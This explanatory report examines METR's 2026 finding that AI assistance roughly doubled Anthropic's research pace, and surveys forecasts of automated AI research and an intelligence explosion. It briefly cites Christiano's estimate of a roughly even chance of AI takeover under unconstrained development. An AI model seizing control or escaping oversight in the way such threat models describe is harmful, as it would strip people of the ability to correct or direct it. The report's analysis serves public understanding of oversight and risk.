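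METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, because a single test doesn't distinguish between models once they all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another model's.

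According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

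Based on everything they saw, most of the METR staff who worked on the project now think that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team still disagreed about this at the end, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

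### How solid the doubling is

Much of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. These internal models make it harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same, though thezvi concedes that one can still argue this from public models alone. The Indian Express lists three internal models, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models.

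The estimate also depends on which companies it covers. When METR added models from other companies, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says this figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, because part of its later progress was then catching up. But the figure is too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, making those models look better than they were.

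Public scores on Epoch AI's index provide a rough check on METR's figure of 1.4. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The best public models gained 32 points in the first 32 months and 20 points in the next twelve. But according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score had already begun to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Allowing for that change, the pace just before November 2025 was about 15 points a year, so the latest year was about a third faster, which is close to METR's figure. However, Epoch AI's scores shift by a few points whenever it recalculates the index, and much of the latest year's gain came with one new model in November 2026.

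METR lists several ways it could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. This is a serious limitation for AI research, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at open-ended judgement. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen again recently, and gains on the index have sometimes understated real-world gains.

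A point on the index also may not always represent the same amount of progress. If moving from 150 to 160 takes a tenfold increase in effective compute and moving from 170 to 180 takes only a fivefold increase, the index will speed up even though effective compute grows at a constant rate. It could equally slow down if later points took larger increases. The index ranks models well, but its slope is a less certain measure of the pace of research.

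Revenue is an even looser measure. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But he notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. If one company started with revenue of $90 million and grew 3.5-fold every year, while another started with $10 million and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

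### Why Anthropic's progress sped up

Anthropic trains on more chips every year, but steady growth in computing power wouldn't cause an acceleration. If training compute quadruples each year, it should add roughly the same number of points to the index each year. Compute would have to start growing much faster to make the index rise twice as fast. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

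The doubling is surprising because, as research gets harder, a company needs more and more effort just to keep up its old pace. Doubling that pace therefore requires a remarkable increase in some other input. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. AI 2027 converts this into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. One way to get that figure is to raise 2 to the power 0.8. The other causes then contribute a factor of about 1.15, and multiplying the two factors gives the doubling.

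The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because the progress speed-up is relative to what progress would have been without AI help, while METR's headline figure is relative to past progress. Over a year or two, a company can change in many ways besides its use of AI, such as by hiring better researchers or finding a new training method.

METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. The 80% figure describes the end of the period, not AI's share of the extra progress over the whole year.

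The acceleration of 2024 is a reason to be cautious about any such estimate. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had almost doubled in pace, and linked this to the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. AI did so little research then that it is unlikely to have been the main cause. If a new training method could nearly double the pace in 2024, another might explain part of the change since October 2025. METR saw internal data on algorithms and on individual researchers' contributions, which should help to separate these causes, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

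METR's report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. In return for access, METR had agreed to let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Others can therefore at least criticise the method behind the 1.9, but they mostly have to take the 80% on trust.

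### A faster pace while people still lead

METR's most important finding about the path to full automation is that the gain came mainly from AI helping people. Researchers at Anthropic described only "signs of life" for major contributions by AI alone. If METR is right, AI research can go well over 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI while people still direct nearly all of it.

Anthropic's monthly ratings fit this. According to Globaia, AI led 1% of research in March 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. Even in August, people closely directed most of the work that AI took part in. A Claude model assigned the ratings, but they are reasonably reliable. They matched the ratings of Anthropic's staff exactly in 59% of cases and came within one level in 97%, whereas two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

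This kind of help can greatly increase output without increasing the share of the work that AI leads. Suppose an analysis used to take a researcher eight hours. It now takes her two, because AI writes the code and draws the charts while she directs each step and checks every result. She does that task four times as fast, even though AI leads none of it.

METR (2026) had warned about this possibility months earlier, in a May review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company that treats full automation as the danger point may pay too little attention to the months before it, when progress is already much faster and people still appear to be in charge.

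The review also criticised Anthropic's survey of how its staff used its model, objecting to the small sample, the broad questions and their framing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as its internal tests of AI research skills and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's autumn assessment replaced some of that evidence with an outside view, but the public still sees little of the underlying data because of redactions.

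### Staff estimates of a twelvefold gain

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, puts the labour speed-up at about tenfold.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence. As Infobae explains, people answered them without much effort, and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips. In its earlier survey of technical workers, METR wrote that the most severe problem with surveys was that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

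Even so, a labour speed-up of 10 or 12 could be compatible with a progress speed-up of 1.7. Under Greenblatt's split, three fifths of AI progress continues at its old speed, so software has to improve 2.75 times as fast to bring the overall speed-up to 1.7. The extra labour needed for that depends on the exponent that converts a labour speed-up into faster software progress.

| Exponent | Labour speed-up needed for software to improve 2.75 times as fast |
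|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29 |
| 0.45 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 |

Cotra's estimate fits an exponent of about 0.44 and the staff's fits about 0.41, both at the upper end of what Forethought's interviews with researchers implied. If the exponent is 0.3, as salaries' share of training costs suggests, even a twelvefold gain would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast. The polls would then have to understate the gain to explain METR's finding, which seems unlikely because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

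By the same arithmetic, staff could report twice the benefit from a new model without the pace of progress changing much. With an exponent of 0.45, a sixfold labour speed-up makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and a twelvefold speed-up makes it 1.8 times as fast.

Greenblatt's own guesses imply a much smaller labour speed-up. He expected a labour speed-up of 3 to make progress 1.6 times as fast, so AI at Anthropic would need to raise the output of research labour only a little more than threefold. If so, the staff's answers are three or four times too high. Someone who uses AI all day could easily make such an error by thinking of the tasks where it helps most and forgetting meetings, waiting and redone work.

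Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted a smaller figure than the staff's. It interprets a fourfold gain as a labour speed-up of 4 in everything technical staff do, including meetings and thinking, and describes that as very unlikely for Mythos. By Greenblatt's rule, however, a gain of roughly that size would produce the speed-up that METR attributes to AI a few models after Mythos.

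Anthropic's ratings of its own work are harder to reconcile with METR's figure. If AI saves 55% of the hours that research used to take, the higher of the estimates based on those ratings, Amdahl's law gives a labour speed-up of only 2.2. With an exponent of 0.45, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Either the ratings understate how much time AI saves, or METR overestimates AI's contribution, or AI adds a lot of useful work that nobody would have done without it.

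The last explanation is plausible, because researchers who can get code with little effort can run tests they would once have skipped. If tasks can partly replace each other, with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, AI that does half of them could raise research output up to about sixfold. That would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is much closer to METR's estimate. Kwa also found that the gain from coding agents alone was above 2 in every model he tried, though some of his METR colleagues disagree.

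### Can the loop sustain itself?

A self-sustaining loop would keep progress accelerating even if Anthropic stopped hiring researchers and buying chips. Before METR's assessment came out, Cunningham and colleagues judged the loop too weak to do this, as did the writer Ramez Naam, who estimated that it fell short by a factor of 5 to 10. Cunningham also co-wrote METR's assessment, with Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk.

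METR's figures allow a rough test of this. Suppose software progress averaged twice its old pace over the past year. Amodei estimated that, at the old pace, better algorithms made the same computing power four times as effective each year. At twice that pace, they would make it 16 times as effective. The average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates implies that research gets harder roughly in proportion to the quality of the software. With the same staff and chips and no help from AI, progress would therefore be only a sixteenth as fast at the end of the year as at the start.

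To cancel out the growing difficulty, AI would have to make software progress 16 times as fast. METR's estimate implies a speedup of about 2.75 times. Because these effects multiply, they should be compared on a logarithmic scale, on which AI offset a little over a third of the growing difficulty (2.75 is about 16 to the power 0.36). More staff and chips had to make up for the rest. If AI makes overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, it offset about a fifth.

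By this calculation, the loop was three to five times too weak to sustain itself. It still falls short with METR's data, but the upper end of Naam's range looks too high. The f × r condition also suggests that the loop falls short if returns to research effort are 1.39. AI would then have to do about 72% of the research, and its share at Anthropic is probably between a quarter and somewhat more than half. But if the returns are 1.9, the threshold is about 53%, and Anthropic could already be near it.

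The gap could also close quickly. The calculation averages over a year in which most of AI's contribution came late, so the loop may be stronger now than that average. It also assumes the company has stopped growing, but Anthropic is still buying chips. Progress can keep accelerating while Anthropic's staff, chips and share of automated work all keep rising, even if the loop would fade without that growth.

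METR can't yet tell whether the acceleration was a single step or the start of a continuing one. A single step could come from tools that everyone at the company has now adopted, after which the pace would stay at about twice the old level. In a continuing acceleration, each new model would speed up work on the next. According to Globaia, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman of the publication Scheme say that one bigger training run possibly produced the jump, and that the real speed-up is only a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. METR's finding about training compute counts against this, but outsiders can't check that finding either.

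METR saw no sign of a significant obstacle in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that could stop further progress within the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

A doubling of the pace of AI progress is also too small to settle the dispute over computing power. METR's estimate implies a speed-up of 2.75 times. This lies between the predictions for ten times the research labour, which are 2.4 times from Epoch AI's figures and 2.8 to 3.2 times from Forethought's. The uncertainty about how much labour AI adds is far larger than the difference between these predictions.

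Some earlier expectations look too low. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR's range starts at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's.

### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up its work rose during the second half of 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and later 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

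METR published a separate review of the August risk report on the same day as its assessment. METR had seen both the public version and a private one, and KSL quotes its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The claim that research was not yet twice as fast could have been literally true, because if AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in October, the speedup was probably smaller in August. But readers of the public report would have been unlikely to guess that the company was about to make two years' worth of progress in a single year.

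That comparison matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to its models' abilities. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which means roughly two years of progress in one year. After reading METR's report alongside the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appears to have crossed that threshold already.

She may well be right, but it depends on whether all acceleration counts or only the part that AI caused. If all of it counts, the index puts Anthropic at 1.9, almost exactly at the threshold of 2, which is well within the interval. If only AI's part counts, the best estimate is 1.7, a little below the threshold. The slow start that METR suspects would also make the threshold easier to reach than the company may have intended. Under any of these readings, a company can pass the threshold while people still choose its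 research questions and approve most of the results.

McCandlish, who is also responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote in the statement printed by ETV Bharat that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He noted METR's view that progress could accelerate further by default. Anthropic expected this, so it had arranged the assessment earlier in the year, well before Amodei called on the industry to slow down. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering where it stands against its policy and new steps on safety and security.

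## What researchers and forecasters expect

Most AI researchers who have thought about the automation of their own work expect it to happen gradually, but they agree much less about how fast AI will improve along the way. In November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, several forecasters moved their predicted dates years earlier. Even the earliest of the new dates allows for months of partial automation.

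### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether the process would feed back on itself, and what companies and governments would do about it.

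Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first makes each researcher faster while people oversee everything, then does parts of projects alone while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One company researcher thought the last step would be short, because a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The later experiment by Kirgis and colleagues counts against this, since their agents did all the engineering for two projects and still judged their own results badly.

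Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself, and most described an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, including at least 14 who did not clearly dismiss self-improvement.

The researchers also disagreed about what stands in the way. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that a few ideas are enormously valuable and most are mediocre, and that even experts with decades of experience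 struggle to tell them apart. The student thought models would struggle more because they tend to learn what is typical in their data.

A company researcher thought human time would stop limiting progress once models could evaluate their own answers. This researcher and another both considered judgement a decisive ability but disagreed about how far away it is. If they are right about its importance, the transition to automated AI research could start gradually and end abruptly.

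The split between AI companies and universities is poor evidence about which side is right. Researchers at AI companies see new models early, and one who had left such a company remembered past objections that had turned out to be false. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks getting a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies, which want to impress investors.

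Of the 20 people who clearly addressed what companies would do with AI that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy thought that a release would help competitors and use up scarce chips. Those who expected a release pointed to the companies' need for revenue. The interviewers didn't ask anyone to assume that governments would stay out, and in seven interviews people suggested that a government might intervene.

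The sample can't show what the field as a whole thinks. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, those who agreed to take part were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The researchers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through contacts and recommendations. Asking all participants to compare their expectations with AI 2027 may also have made their answers more similar.

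The interviews also predate most of the evidence from 2026. One company researcher suggested watching for AI that could succeed at 40-hour tasks half the time, and thought this might take five more doublings of about four months each, or until spring 2027. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that Claude Mythos could already manage tasks of about 40 hours, although METR could confirm only 16. If Todd was right, AI reached this milestone about a year early, while people were still directing nearly all of the research.

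### Why the same data fit several forecasts

The workshop that Toner and colleagues summarize took place a month before these interviews and ended without agreement on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. The four outcomes it considered, from explosion to expanding pie, depend on different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI's share of a company's research rose from 26% to 60% and progress got somewhat faster, a supporter of any of the four could explain it.

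| Outcome | Main assumption | Possible explanation of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find | The feedback loop is gaining strength |
| Fizzle | Improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them | AI is using up the easy improvements |
| Amdahl's law | AI can't do some necessary tasks | AI has taken over the easy tasks, and the rest will soon set the pace |
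| Expanding pie | Research keeps creating new work for people | People have moved on to work that the old list of tasks leaves out |

Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the disagreement, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. They still want companies to publish more, because there is currently too little evidence even to follow the trend.

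None of the four outcomes requires a company or government to slow research on purpose. If a company did so by keeping people in charge of 40% of its research, outsiders could easily conclude that AI was unable to do that 40%.

### Forecasts revised in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, made the largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi.

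A company reaches the milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This falls somewhat short of full automation. For example, if AI alone produced 60 units of research a month, people alone 10, and the two together 100, the company would have reached the milestone but would still lose 40% of its output without its human researchers.

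Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the milestone will arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in software research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
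| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The model gives the earliest date because it includes the further speed-up from automation, which the first three methods leave out. Its date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than in most of the original runs.

The third method's forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve. At the recent rate of five percentage points a month, the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads would reach 90% in September 2027 and 100% two months later. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, the ratio of AI-led research to the rest would grow by the same factor each month. If it kept growing as fast as it did between June and August, AI would lead 90% of the research by about May 2027. In both cases a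 person would still supervise. Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous, so there is no trend in full autonomy to extrapolate.

The AI Futures Project has long expected only a short interval between automated coding and automated research. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for this at mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts, with Kokotajlo giving even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The two medians are about half a year apart, or slightly more. This gap is only a rough guide to the interval he expects, because each median summarizes many possible futures.

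In the AI 2027 scenario, getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 was at 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if it continued at that pace, the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate to about 75%, which would shorten the transition to 16 months.

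AI's share of research leadership at Anthropic passed 20% in July 2026. If that share roughly matches the automation share and full automation arrives in December 2027, the transition from 20% to 100% would take about 17 months, so the new dates don't imply a jump from low automation to high. Davidson gave this transition about a 30% chance of taking less than three years, so the AI Futures Project's forecast is fast by his standards but within the range he took seriously.

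Christiano gave his Hinton Lectures in the same month. He expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research. This is consistent with his 2018 argument for intermediate levels, since AI could pass through all of them in a year or two. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he allows for some restraint by companies and governments. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't do that, but he considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He says any such number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a model or past cases to calculate it from.

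The most extreme forecast is in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR couldn't tell whether the acceleration would continue or had been a single step, and Cotra, who works at METR, hadn't seen the unredacted report.

Todd wrote in spring 2026 that current trends would probably bring "something like AGI and an intelligence explosion" in three to four years, or in one to two if progress accelerated. He thought then that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. METR's higher estimate supports his faster scenario, which would put an intelligence explosion between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Like Cotra's calculation, both of Todd's forecasts extend trends, so they don't account for any deliberate slowdown.

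Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, is more cautious about 2027. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such AI existed by the end of 2028. He expects all of these dates to move later if companies or governments slow development.

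### Forecasters who expect people to remain a bottleneck

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI does 100% of the tasks in most office jobs. He thinks AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise, and that this will limit the pace of change. He worked on the experiment in which AI agents failed at open-ended research, but his forecast doesn't rely on it, because he thinks AI may soon overcome the weaknesses it revealed.

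Narayanan relies more on what happened to programming. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers everywhere use similar models and end up with similar ideas.

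This is a good reason not to equate 100% on Anthropic's index with full automation. But Narayanan's prediction is hard to test, because anything people still do could count as work between the tasks. METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that progress can be fast even with a human bottleneck. And companies may not want to keep that bottleneck. Narayanan values it as a way for people to stay in control, but a professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means".

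From records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts and benchmarks suggest. The forecasts he criticises predict that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. But at OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

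Naam's data are closer to real work than a benchmark is, but they cover only a few months. Staff may also respond to a better model by giving it harder tasks of the same length, in which case task length would understate the improvement. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable records, while the AI Futures Project's new forecast relies mainly on Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied. Neither Narayanan's forecast nor Naam's depends on anyone deliberately slowing AI down.

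### Shared data and past mistakes

Agreement among the forecasters who expect rapid automation is weaker evidence than it looks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. Cotra's post thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on METR's assessment. Greenblatt also helped write the report on the July 2025 workshop. People who know each other are likely to have heard the same arguments, though they can still reach their own conclusions.

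The shared data are a bigger problem. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their revision, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The methods in their table that don't directly use METR's estimate still use other figures from Anthropic, such as its staff polls and its ratings of its own research.

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy less when their errors come from the same data. Suppose five forecasts are each typically wrong by 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about 5 months. If four fifths of the variance in their errors comes from shared data, the average is typically wrong by about 11 months, which is barely better than a single forecast.

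Past forecasts give some reason to expect faster progress than most people predict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

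Todd's results don't mean that every forecast should move earlier. Todd scored predictions about what AI would be able to do, and companies may take longer to turn new abilities into automated research. AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress, which reached only 65% to 75% of what it had predicted.

The AI Futures Project has since both overestimated and underestimated how much AI speeds up progress before full automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the project had come to expect less help from AI before that point. Less than a year later, METR's estimate of that help was far higher than the project had expected. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times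 as fast by November 2026. The project has now moved its dates by years twice because it revised its estimates of this speed-up, and METR's range for the overall acceleration still runs from a factor of 1.3 to 3.
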